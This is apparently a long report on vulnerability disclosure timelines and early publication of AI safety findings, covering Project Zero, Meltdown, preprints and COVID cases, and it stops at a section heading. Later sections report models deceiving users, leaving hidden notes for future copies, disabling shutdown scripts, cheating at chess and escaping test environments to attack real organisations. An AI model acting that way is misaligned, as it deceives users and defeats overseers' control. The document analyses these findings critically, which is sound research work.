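CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline for publishing a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to an industry standard or the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days tough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also argues that if no responsible body published unfixed flaws, frustrated researchers would do so themselves to force vendors to act.

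From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. It allowed only seven days if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, because secrecy then mostly prevents the victims from learning about it.

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explained that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details afterwards gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero will also shorten the main deadline in steps. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced an even faster change for flaws the company finds in other people's software.

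| Policy | Time before publication | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, case by case |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely fix | 7 days |
| Project Zero, current | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | 30 days for the more serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |

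Both organisations shortened their deadlines mainly because somebody else is now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding it in any month, the chance over three months is about 14%. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to about 66%, and the embargo protects nobody if an attacker does find the flaw. In the earlier formula for when to wait, a higher chance of rediscovery raises L, the share of avertable harm that occurs during the delay.

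Vendors gave Project Zero some good reasons not to cut the deadline all at once. Vendors who couldn't meet a much shorter deadline might stop trying, and others might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones that had no deadline. Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat objects more broadly in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), arguing that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust.

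Project Zero's record for 2026 shows how hard the shorter deadlines are to meet. By 3 November, its *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports as resolved. Vendors had resolved 54 of them within 90 days, but only 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. Six more reports were past their deadlines and still unfixed. These figures may overstate the difficulty, since a vendor with 90 days has little reason to finish in 30, but they may also understate it, because the 57 exclude the slowest repairs to recent flaws, which were still under way.

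Researchers also have to enforce their deadlines. When Anthropic announced its new policy, it acknowledged that it had left some serious flaws unpublished past its existing 90-day limit, and it gave those projects another 30 days. Each delay may have been justified, but vendors learn what to expect from researchers' actions as well as their announced policies.

### Faster fixes and faster attacks

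The best-known evidence that publication makes vendors release fixes sooner comes from the early 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a fix, and that instant disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. The 2010 journal version of the study reports much the same result, with disclosure multiplying the chance of a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half.

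Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of this difference may come from the flaws themselves. The study also measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. Project Zero's evidence on deadlines is more direct but weaker. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates, though other things surely changed in those years.

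Attackers also respond to publication. In 2015 Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. According to a Temple University summary of the study, full disclosure led to attacks that started earlier and reached more of the vulnerable systems, but also ended sooner, so the total volume of attacks didn't change. Earlier attacks are worse for users if the fix hasn't arrived. Publication therefore helps users only if it speeds up the fix by more than it speeds up the attacks, and neither study measured both.

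Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws made little difference to attackers, because turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skill, and anyone with that skill could find other flaws to use. That argument is much weaker now that AI can do much of that work. AI therefore makes a long embargo less protective and publishing an unfixed flaw more dangerous. A shorter deadline solves both problems only if vendors also write fixes faster, which is presumably why Project Zero is giving them until 2028 to reach 30 days.

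### A notice without details

In July 2025 Project Zero began testing a *bare notice*, a public statement that somebody has reported a problem, to whom and when, without its details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline would expire, but keep the technical details under embargo (Willis, 2025).

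The notices were meant for companies that build other people's components into their products. A graphics chip maker may have a fix for its driver long before the phone makers that use the chip pass it on to their customers. A phone maker that sees the notice knows to ask for the fix. Willis conceded that some vendors don't supply such companies, and that a notice may bring those vendors only unwelcome attention.

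Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about such notices. A notice puts pressure on the vendor, but readers can't tell from it how serious the flaw is, so they may worry too much or too little. Google also competes with many of the companies it names.

Willis thought that the notices would not help attackers, because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. But Art Manion of CERT/CC had warned some years earlier, in testimony to the US Senate (*Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, 2018), that telling the public about a problem without also providing a defence gives attackers an advantage. Willis seems right about a notice that names only a large product, but a notice about a small program with few features would narrow attackers' search much more.

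The trial has become regular practice, and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* states that the notices will continue under the new rules. In early November, the 2026 list had 44 reports still within their deadlines and six overdue. Five of the overdue reports concerned Google's Android and Pixel products, the oldest of them reported in March. Anyone can therefore see that Google's own teams miss the deadline too, which partly answers the worry about competitors.

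It is harder to tell whether the notices achieve their main purpose. Project Zero wanted to track how long a fix takes to reach a user's device, but the list gives the date of the first protected device as "unknown" for 46 of the 57 resolved reports. There is also no comparable group of flaws without notices.

An AI overseer could publish bare notices of its own. Project Zero reports so many flaws that a single notice is unremarkable, but a notice from an overseer that seldom comments on individual products would alarm customers without telling them what to do. Here too, routine publication would help, by making each notice less alarming. The overseer could also add a broad category such as "may disclose private data", which would reveal little about the flaw and let customers decide which folders to lock. Even without a category, the notice would make it hard for a developer to hide a report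 indefinitely.

### The embargo that ended six days early

In June 2017 researchers told chip makers about two related sets of flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them in advance. The guesses leave traces that an attacker could use to work out passwords and other private data. The flaws affected most of the world's computers, and some could be fully fixed only with new chips.

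Under Project Zero's normal rules, the details would have become public at the end of August. The team agreed to postpone publication until 9 January 2018. Several competing companies had to prepare fixes together, and secrecy became harder to maintain. Manion dates the first public clues to November 2017. Willison (2018) says the biggest clues came from engineers adding the fixes to the operating system Linux, whose code anyone can read. One observer noticed that the changes looked like a security fix made under deadline pressure.

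On 3 January 2018, Google disclosed a set of CPU flaws earlier than planned. It explained in *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) that press reports and growing speculation had increased the risk that attackers would exploit them. By then, waiting longer would mainly have kept the information from people who weren't looking for it.

Many of those who had to respond were caught by surprise. SecurityWeek reported that the companies had not told CERT/CC or its government counterpart, US-CERT, in advance. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) quotes a senator as saying that only IBM had contacted the US government before publication. Some fixes also did damage. One from Intel made computers unstable, one from Microsoft stopped some machines from starting, and another let any user of certain older Windows systems take complete control of the computer.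 Manion attributes these failures partly to the complexity of the flaws and partly to a lack of time.

Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful", since the main vendors cooperated and protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had put too much effort into preventing a leak and too little into preparing for one. He advised telling more of the people who would have to respond, accepting a somewhat higher risk of a leak, and keeping the embargo shorter when many parties are involved.

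An AI overseer can prepare for a leak with little effort by writing its provisional warning on the day it reports privately to the developer. If the news gets out, the overseer can publish within the hour. Without a prepared text, the first account most people read will be someone else's guess.

### Early reports to the authorities

The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software, also requires vendors in the European Union to report to the authorities in stages. From 11 September 2026, they must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Most of the law's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

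A manufacturer must send a first warning, which can be very brief, within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or a severe incident. Within 72 hours, it must describe the general nature of the problem and any steps that it has taken or that users can take. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour report.

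These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the public. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users, and the national team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries if sharing it would create a security risk.

The timetable is a good model for reporting under uncertainty, because nobody expects the 24-hour report to explain the cause. A manufacturer that knows it can add to its report two days later has less reason to wait until it is sure. But the Act places these duties on manufacturers, not on outside overseers. The duties also apply only when attackers exploit a flaw or a severe incident occurs, so a worrying laboratory test result would normally not count.

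### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI researchers have fewer settled customs to follow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers, which found that none fully protected outside researchers who tested their systems in good faith. The companies' terms often prohibited such tests, so a researcher who reported a flaw risked losing an account or facing legal action.

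*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form and that developers run reporting programmes with legal protection for participants. It also proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected, a role similar to CERT/CC's in software.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One channel asked for as many as 53 pieces of information and another for seven. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models often didn't know where to report it, and recipients did not normally pass reports on. FLARE-AI is a single form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and public databases. It would save overseers a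 lot of work, but it can't make a developer fix anything, so deadlines would still matter.

AI flaws are also harder to define than software flaws. In August 2024, 495 people at a hacking conference looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). The judges most often rejected a report because it showed one bad answer of a kind they already knew about, which was little evidence of how often the model failed. They eventually paid $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one.

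An embargo that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" is hard to apply when an update only makes the flaw less frequent. If a model leaked files in 5% of test runs before an update and 1% afterwards, the developer may call the flaw fixed and the overseer may disagree. Even with ordinary software, Project Zero had to exchange several messages per flaw to settle whether a vendor had fixed it. Under its new policy, it publishes on the same day whether or not the flaw is fixed. AI overseers should do the same, and publish the remaining failure rate along with their finding.

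### Three hard cases for an embargo

Developers can train a model to resist a particular trick that gets around its safeguards, but they don't know how to make it resist every such trick, so an embargo that lasts until the repair is complete might never end. When fixing a flaw in ordinary software requires a change to critical infrastructure or a technical standard, Anthropic negotiates a separate timetable with the vendor. Silvanovich urges vendors to plan other ways to protect users while they have no fix.

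The developer of an AI agent might reduce the risk from a weakness by switching off a feature, limiting which files the agent can open, or requiring a person to approve certain actions. The embargo should last about as long as these steps take, which may be days. After that, secrecy mainly keeps customers from taking their own precautions. The overseer can publish the weakness and the precautions without including the wording that triggers the weakness.

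Models from several companies sometimes share a flaw, so the same trick works on all of them. If an overseer tells only one company, the other companies' customers stay exposed, but each additional company told is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each company that knows has an independent 2% chance of leaking in any month. With three companies, the chance of a leak over six months is about 30%. With 20 companies, it is about 33% in the first month and 91% over six months.

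The 2% figure is invented and probably too high for a routine case. Manion knew of only a few leaks from organisations that CERT/CC had notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. But a flaw in every leading AI model would attract far more interest than most of those cases. The pattern also holds at lower rates, and supports his advice to shorten the embargo as the group grows. The first company to change its model may also give the secret away, as the Linux engineers did, so the companies need to agree on a date.

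Whoever sets an embargo must also decide whom to tell before publication. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing cause leaks and slower repairs. CERT/CC shares reports more widely. Its approach seems better for a flaw that several AI models share, since only a model's developer can repair it. A small developer that hears of the flaw only on publication day would have no time to protect its customers.

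Some developers let anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can release a better version later but can't recall copies of the old one, and people can keep using those for as long as they like. A fix may therefore never reach every computer that runs the model.

How an overseer should disclose a flaw depends on who would be hurt. If the model leaks its own user's files, the user wants to replace it, so an ordinary short embargo followed by publication works well. If the model helps people build weapons, the users who worry the overseer most won't replace it. Waiting for a new version doesn't protect anyone from them, and a detailed warning might tell them which model to download.

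In that second situation, an overseer should report to the government in confidence and keep any public statement general. Suppliers of dangerous materials could tighten their checks without knowing exactly what the model can do. The private report is most useful before the weights are released, while the developer can still decide not to release them. An overseer that tests such a model should therefore agree with the developer beforehand that release will wait for the results.

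### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 at Anthropic's request before release. In some tests, the model deceived its users and acted against its developers' intentions. It forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Many of the test scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. It still found deception so often that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, either to the public or for use inside the company.

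The public learned of this on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released a later version of the model and included Apollo's advice in the accompanying safety report, called a system card. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to a training problem, which it said it had largely fixed.

The delay put the public at little extra risk because no customer could use the early version. The risk may have been higher inside the company, since Apollo's advice also covered internal use and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had followed that part.

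People outside Anthropic and Apollo also lost the chance to ask what evidence showed that Anthropic's repair was good enough, or whether Apollo would test the repaired model, while the answers could still affect the release. By the time they read that an evaluator had advised against an earlier version, Anthropic had already decided that the repair was good enough.

In return, they got a more useful account. An announcement on the day Apollo finished its tests would have reported alarming behaviour with no known cause, in a model that Anthropic was still changing. Many readers would have remembered the alarm and missed the later correction. The system card contained the finding together with Apollo's doubts about its practical importance and Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic also had time to work on the problem without defending itself in public.

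The delay was therefore reasonable, but the arrangement had a weakness that Project Zero's deadlines are designed to avoid. Anthropic published the advice in its own document, on a release date it chose. If the company had postponed the release for a year while its staff used the early version, nothing in that timetable would have required the finding to be published. Contracts can also give a developer control over what an evaluator publishes. Apollo and Anthropic could have kept nearly all the benefits of the delay by agreeing at the start to publish the finding on release or after 90 days, whichever came first.

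## Publishing findings before peer review

When an embargo ends, an overseer still has to decide how much checking its finding needs before the public sees it. Scientific journals send each paper to outside experts for *peer review*, which usually takes months. Most AI overseers don't wait for that and publish reports, blog posts or *preprints*, which are papers that authors put on a public server before a journal has finished reviewing them. Doctors and biologists also published findings before review on a huge scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their experience shows which early findings get corrected quickly and which don't.

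### What preprint servers check

Most AI preprints appear on arXiv. Its moderators check that a paper is genuine research on a suitable subject, but not whether its results are correct. The medical server medRxiv is stricter, because patients may act on what they read. Its screeners look for plagiarism, missing ethical approval, unregistered trials and claims that could endanger public health, though they don't verify results either. Each medRxiv paper carries a notice warning that it hasn't been peer-reviewed and that doctors shouldn't base treatment on it. The stamp on an arXiv paper gives only its number, subject and date.

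Authors can post a corrected version at any time, and the server keeps the dated earlier versions so that readers can see what changed. This suits a provisional warning. If authors withdraw a paper, a notice goes on the record, but readers can usually still open the earlier versions.

Preprint servers normally withdraw a paper only when its authors ask, which is a weakness when the authors are at fault. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) describes how the university lost confidence in a preprint about AI and scientific discovery and, six months after it appeared, had to formally ask arXiv to withdraw it. Some servers do act on their own judgement. Retraction Watch's *Paper used to support claims that ivermectin reduces COVID-19 hospitalizations is withdrawn* (2022) reports that the social science server SocArXiv removed a study of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin that it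 considered misleading.

### Three early results from the pandemic

On 16 June 2020 the researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, announced in a press release, before they had a paper to show, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. They reported that the drug cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen, and that it did not help patients who needed neither. The British health service adopted the drug the same day. A preprint followed within a week and a journal article on 17 July, with estimated reductions of 36% and 18%.

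By the trial's figures, doctors could prevent one death for roughly every eight ventilated patients they treated with dexamethasone, and waiting for the journal would have delayed this news by a month. Some doctors reasonably complained about science by press release, because they couldn't check the analysis. The evidence was still strong, since the trial had randomly assigned more than 6,000 patients to dexamethasone or usual care. The brief press release gave the main numbers for each group.

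The second case was a false alarm. On 31 January 2020, a group in Delhi posted a preprint on bioRxiv, medRxiv's sister server for biology, reporting that four short stretches of the new virus's spike protein resembled parts of HIV. They thought the resemblance was unlikely to be accidental, and many readers took this as evidence that somebody had engineered the virus. Other scientists searched public databases and found the same short sequences in many unrelated organisms. The group withdrew the preprint on 2 February.

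That correction took only two days because the virus's genetic sequence was public, anyone with the right training could repeat the comparison in minutes, and the authors accepted the criticism. The rumour that the virus was engineered lasted much longer.

Publishing early went far worse with ivermectin. In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a preprint on Research Square describing what they said was a randomised trial. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* puts the reported reduction in deaths at more than 90%. The trial was one of the largest of ivermectin at the time, so it strongly influenced *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many trials.

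Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, was among the first to find serious problems with the paper, according to CodeBlue's *Huge Study Claiming Ivermectin Effective Against Covid-19 Retracted Amid Fraud, Plagiarism Concerns* (2021). Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* says that Research Square, the server hosting the paper, removed it swiftly after the outlet got in touch. Research Square cited plagiarism and anomalies in the data that no revised version could reasonably fix. It removed the paper on 14 July 2021, eight months after the paper appeared.

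Most of the delay came before the complaint. The strongest evidence of trouble was in the individual patient records, which were behind a paywall and a password, and the researchers who pooled the trial with others had mostly relied on its summary figures. The correction then reached later papers slowly. Retraction Watch reported in *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) that nearly four weeks after the withdrawal, a journal's online version of a meta-analysis by Andrew Hill and colleagues, which included the trial, still had no link to the journal's notice of concern. Cruciani acknowledged in *Correction* that a review submitted in August 2021 still counted the trial because its authors didn't know about the withdrawal.

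Both reviews appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so peer review did not stop the bad data from spreading. Hill's team later changed its method. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) graded each trial by the quality of its data and checked the raw records where they could. They found four prevention trials, rated one as potentially fraudulent and two as having a high risk of bias, and found no significant effect on confirmed infections.

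An overseer can help critics catch its errors quickly, as they did with the HIV preprint but not the ivermectin one, by publishing the records they need to check its findings. It should also keep a list of the people and organisations it knows are relying on its warning, so that it can send them any correction, which they might not see on its website.

### How often the conclusions change

Most preprints are not like these famous cases. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the versions that journals published by the end of April 2020. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers (about 15 of 87) and 7.2% of the others (about 7 of 97). Only one paper contradicted its preprint.

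A later review, *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, looked at 152 trials that researchers had posted as preprints in 2021. Journals had published 119 of them. The preprint and the journal article differed in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions for 65 of those 119 trials, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

Both studies could compare only the preprints that reached a journal, and bad papers are presumably less likely to get there, so the results don't establish that 98% of such preprints are right. Journals had published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints in Brierley's sample by its cut-off date. The Elgazzar preprint would never have entered this kind of comparison. A conclusion may also survive review unchanged because the reviewers missed the same error as the authors.

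AI safety has no equivalent figures. When researchers at AISI surveyed work on deceptive AI in mid-2025, they found no main study that had been formally peer reviewed.

News readers often don't learn that a study is unreviewed. Alice Fleerackers and colleagues examined online coverage of COVID-19 preprints early in the pandemic and found that only about half of the stories used any wording that stressed the uncertainty, such as "preprint" or "preliminary". An overseer therefore can't count on news readers seeing a label at the top of its report. It has to state the uncertainty in the sentence that journalists will copy, preferably as a number, given the experiments on how readers react to vague words.

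### Models that disabled a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published one of the best-known early warnings of 2025 in a series of posts on X. Its researchers had given several models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and continued with the problems.

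OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow one. More alarmingly, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs after Palisade added the sentence "allow yourself to be shut down". With that sentence added, a smaller OpenAI model called codex-mini interfered in 12 of 100 runs, and o4-mini in one.

The story spread at once. The OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, is dated 25 May, a day after the first posts. TechRepublic published *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) a week later. Readers could not tell from either headline that o3 had allowed the shutdown in 93 of the 100 runs in which it was told to.

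Critics quickly objected that the instructions conflicted, since the model was supposed to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them. Palisade responded by running more than a hundred further experiments, describing them in July in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, and releasing the code and all the transcripts. Clearer instructions generally reduced the interference but didn't end it. Codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

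That 47% is much higher than the original 12%, even though the instruction was clearer. Palisade had changed the set-up in the meantime, and the most important change was moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt more weight than user messages, and Palisade could not explain the result. Because the rate changes so much with the position of one sentence, it is weak evidence of how often a model would interfere in other settings.

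Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda developed the objection about conflicting instructions in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, also in July. They rebuilt the test from Palisade's transcripts and ran it 1,000 times for each version of the instructions, mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately.

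| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The third and fourth versions also removed the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs of each. Zero cases in 500 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, but the result is strong evidence that the models were trying to finish the task rather than protect themselves. A model with a strong drive to survive should have interfered more when told it would be wiped and replaced.

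Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though. In one prompt, Palisade told the model in capitals that it must allow the shutdown, and added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Even with instructions this clear, OpenAI's models often disabled the shutdown script. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test, and the models obeyed them much less reliably than DeepMind's prompts, although both wordings were clear to a human reader. Rajamanoharan and Nanda regard this as a real accident risk, because a user can't be sure that an agent will take an instruction as intended.

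Palisade's paper followed in September. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* summarises that paper as finding that several leading models sometimes bypass a shutdown mechanism to complete a task, which is close to the critics' explanation.

The core of the first claim held up, since some models did disable a shutdown script after a plain instruction to allow the shutdown, and anyone can read the transcripts. A survival instinct, which many readers inferred from the story, did not hold up as an explanation of this test, and Palisade's researchers said in July that they mostly didn't favour it either. The percentages apply only to the exact set-ups that produced them. Palisade itself judged that the models of the time posed no significant threat to human control.

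If the models posed no immediate threat, waiting for Palisade to run one more test would have done little harm. The obvious check was a version of the prompt that put the shutdown first, and another 100 runs of a few maths problems would hardly have delayed the posts. The early warning was still worth making because it brought out the objection and prompted much better experiments, but it would have been better with that extra condition.

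### The 80% ransomware figure

In an April 2025 working paper from MIT's business school, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues studied 2,811 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They reported that 80.83% of the attacks came from "threat actors utilizing AI". Their summary shortened this to the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks, and the subtitle made much the same claim.

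The two statements are very different. The researchers listed criminal groups that they believed used AI, then counted every attack by those groups, whether or not AI had played any part in it. The total of 2,272 attacks is exactly the sum for eight groups named in the paper. LockBit alone accounts for 815 of them, so removing it from the list would cut the headline figure from 81% to 52%.

The paper shows other signs of haste. It gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 malware outbreaks, as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both spread by ordinary programmed rules. It also swaps two groups' attack counts between the text and the table.

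The figure nevertheless circulated for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks. Then Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of these groups, called the MIT paper "almost complete nonsense". Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, said he had laughed at the title and even harder at the method, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT took the paper down and promised an update. Michael Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that criminals were increasingly using AI and that somebody should find a way to measure it.

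Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration and employed some of the co-authors. These ties were a reason to have someone independent check the number, though they don't prove it wrong.

The hazard itself was real. By July 2026 the security company NCC Group was describing Jadepuffer, an AI-driven threat that can break in, steal data and encrypt a victim's systems without a human directing each step (Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026)). This doesn't validate the 80% statistic about 2023 and 2024. The inflated figure was harmful even though the danger was growing, because security teams that remembered it had a reason to dismiss the next report.

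Palisade's claim got narrower under criticism and the MIT one collapsed, and I think the main reason is what each had counted.

Palisade counted events it observed in individual runs, which other people could inspect. The MIT team counted attacks by groups with a certain reputation, so it had no smaller, well-supported finding to fall back on.

### Claiming too much

In July 2025, twelve researchers at AISI made a broader complaint about early publication. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that humans don't want.

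Those attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language seemed very successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected many such stories, but nobody had worked out how often an impressive combination would turn up by chance. Then Herb Terrace of Columbia University recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim was begging for an orange in its longest "sentence", which had 16 signs.

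Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the scheming research relies on striking anecdotes, lacks comparison groups, uses vague theories, and attributes intentions to models without good evidence. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In an experiment on cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence of cheating. But the experimenters' definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

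They also suggest a useful test for stories about shutdowns, which is to give a model two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend and see whether it wavers in the same way. If it does, the original result was frightening because of the story, not the behaviour. The DeepMind experiments were based on similar reasoning, and the interference stopped when the conflict was removed.

The critique is weaker on when to publish. Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic, saying that the importance of an outcome shouldn't affect how anyone assesses the evidence. They are right about estimating the probability of a hazard, but the probability needed to justify a warning should fall as the stakes rise. An overseer can put the chance of a frightening fault at 30%, refuse to round it up, and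 still warn people. Summerfield and colleagues accept that releasing a rougher report early is sometimes justified, since including every possible comparison could delay a study until it no longer matters, but they thought the field had put too much emphasis on speed. They were writing before the incidents of 2026, in which agents acted against real organisations and not just characters in a test.

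In August 2025 METR published notes on how to word a surprising result that readers will probably misunderstand. It had just found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Its staff expected people to conclude that AI was useless, which they did not believe. They considered leading with another finding, that the programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them. That finding had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold in other settings.

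They decided against playing down the slowdown, because that would have been safe only if their own view of AI was correct, and they acknowledged that they were surely wrong about some things. So the main chart showed that AI had slowed the developers down. They put the context in its title and subtitle, including how experienced the developers were, how large their projects were and how many people took part, because they expected many people to see only the chart. They had learned this from an earlier METR result on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Although that paper discussed its limits at length, many readers still thought it covered every kind of task instead of only software tasks that a computer can score.

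Putting caveats in the headline addresses one of the AISI team's complaints, that people cite a paper as firmer evidence than it is despite the caveats in its text. A caveat in the headline is much harder to leave out. Palisade's first result would fit in one line: "o3 disabled a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs after we told it to allow shutdown." That is less exciting than a headline about a model defying its makers, but nothing in it needed correcting later.

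METR's reasoning also applies to the opposite bias. An overseer that fears a hazard will be tempted to lead with its most worrying interpretation, just as METR was tempted to lead with the one that fitted its views. Reporting the observation before interpreting it protects readers from both biases.

### Checks that take days

An overseer with an urgent concern can't wait months for peer review, but it can get some of the same benefit in less than a week. In the invented case of the leaking agent, a repeat test whose errors were independent of the first test's was worth a delay of up to about four days.

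The best way to check whether the test itself caused the result is to have a second team build its own version from a short description, because rerunning the original code would reproduce any faults in it. Rebuilding a simple experiment needn't take long. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published an account by a participant who set aside one week in December 2025 to rebuild the Palisade test from end to end.

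Quick repeats of an experiment need enough runs to be informative. One reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* tried a reworded prompt about 15 times by hand and saw no interference. If the true rate of interference were 7%, there would be a 34% chance of seeing none in 15 runs. With 100 runs, that chance falls below 0.1%.

Releasing transcripts takes even less effort and lets critics start immediately. DeepMind's team worked from the transcripts alone, before Palisade had shared its code. Another reader later edited the prompt in the released code to test whether the models were behaving as though someone would grade them on finishing the task, an explanation Palisade hadn't tried. An overseer can't publish transcripts that contain a working attack or a customer's data, but it can show them in confidence to one or two outsiders and publish the counts.

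A named critic can read the draft before it comes out. Thorough outside reviews are too slow for this. METR published its assessments of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November, and its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A critic with two days can still answer a narrow question, such as whether the headline follows from what the researchers counted. A ransomware specialist could have answered that question about the MIT paper in an afternoon.

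The critic should be inclined to doubt the result, have no financial tie to the overseer or the developer, and be bound by any embargo. The overseer should then publish the critic's name, how long they had to review the finding, and anything they still dispute. If the critic thinks the overseer has the cause wrong, the overseer can publish the observation without the cause.

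## Early disclosures of the 2026 AI testing incidents and how they were revised

In July 2026, AISI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both published accounts within about a week, while still investigating. AISI said it did not yet know what its agents had understood about their situation. Anthropic offered an explanation, but decided six weeks later that it had been too favourable to its models.

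On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later.

### AISI's report of 4 August

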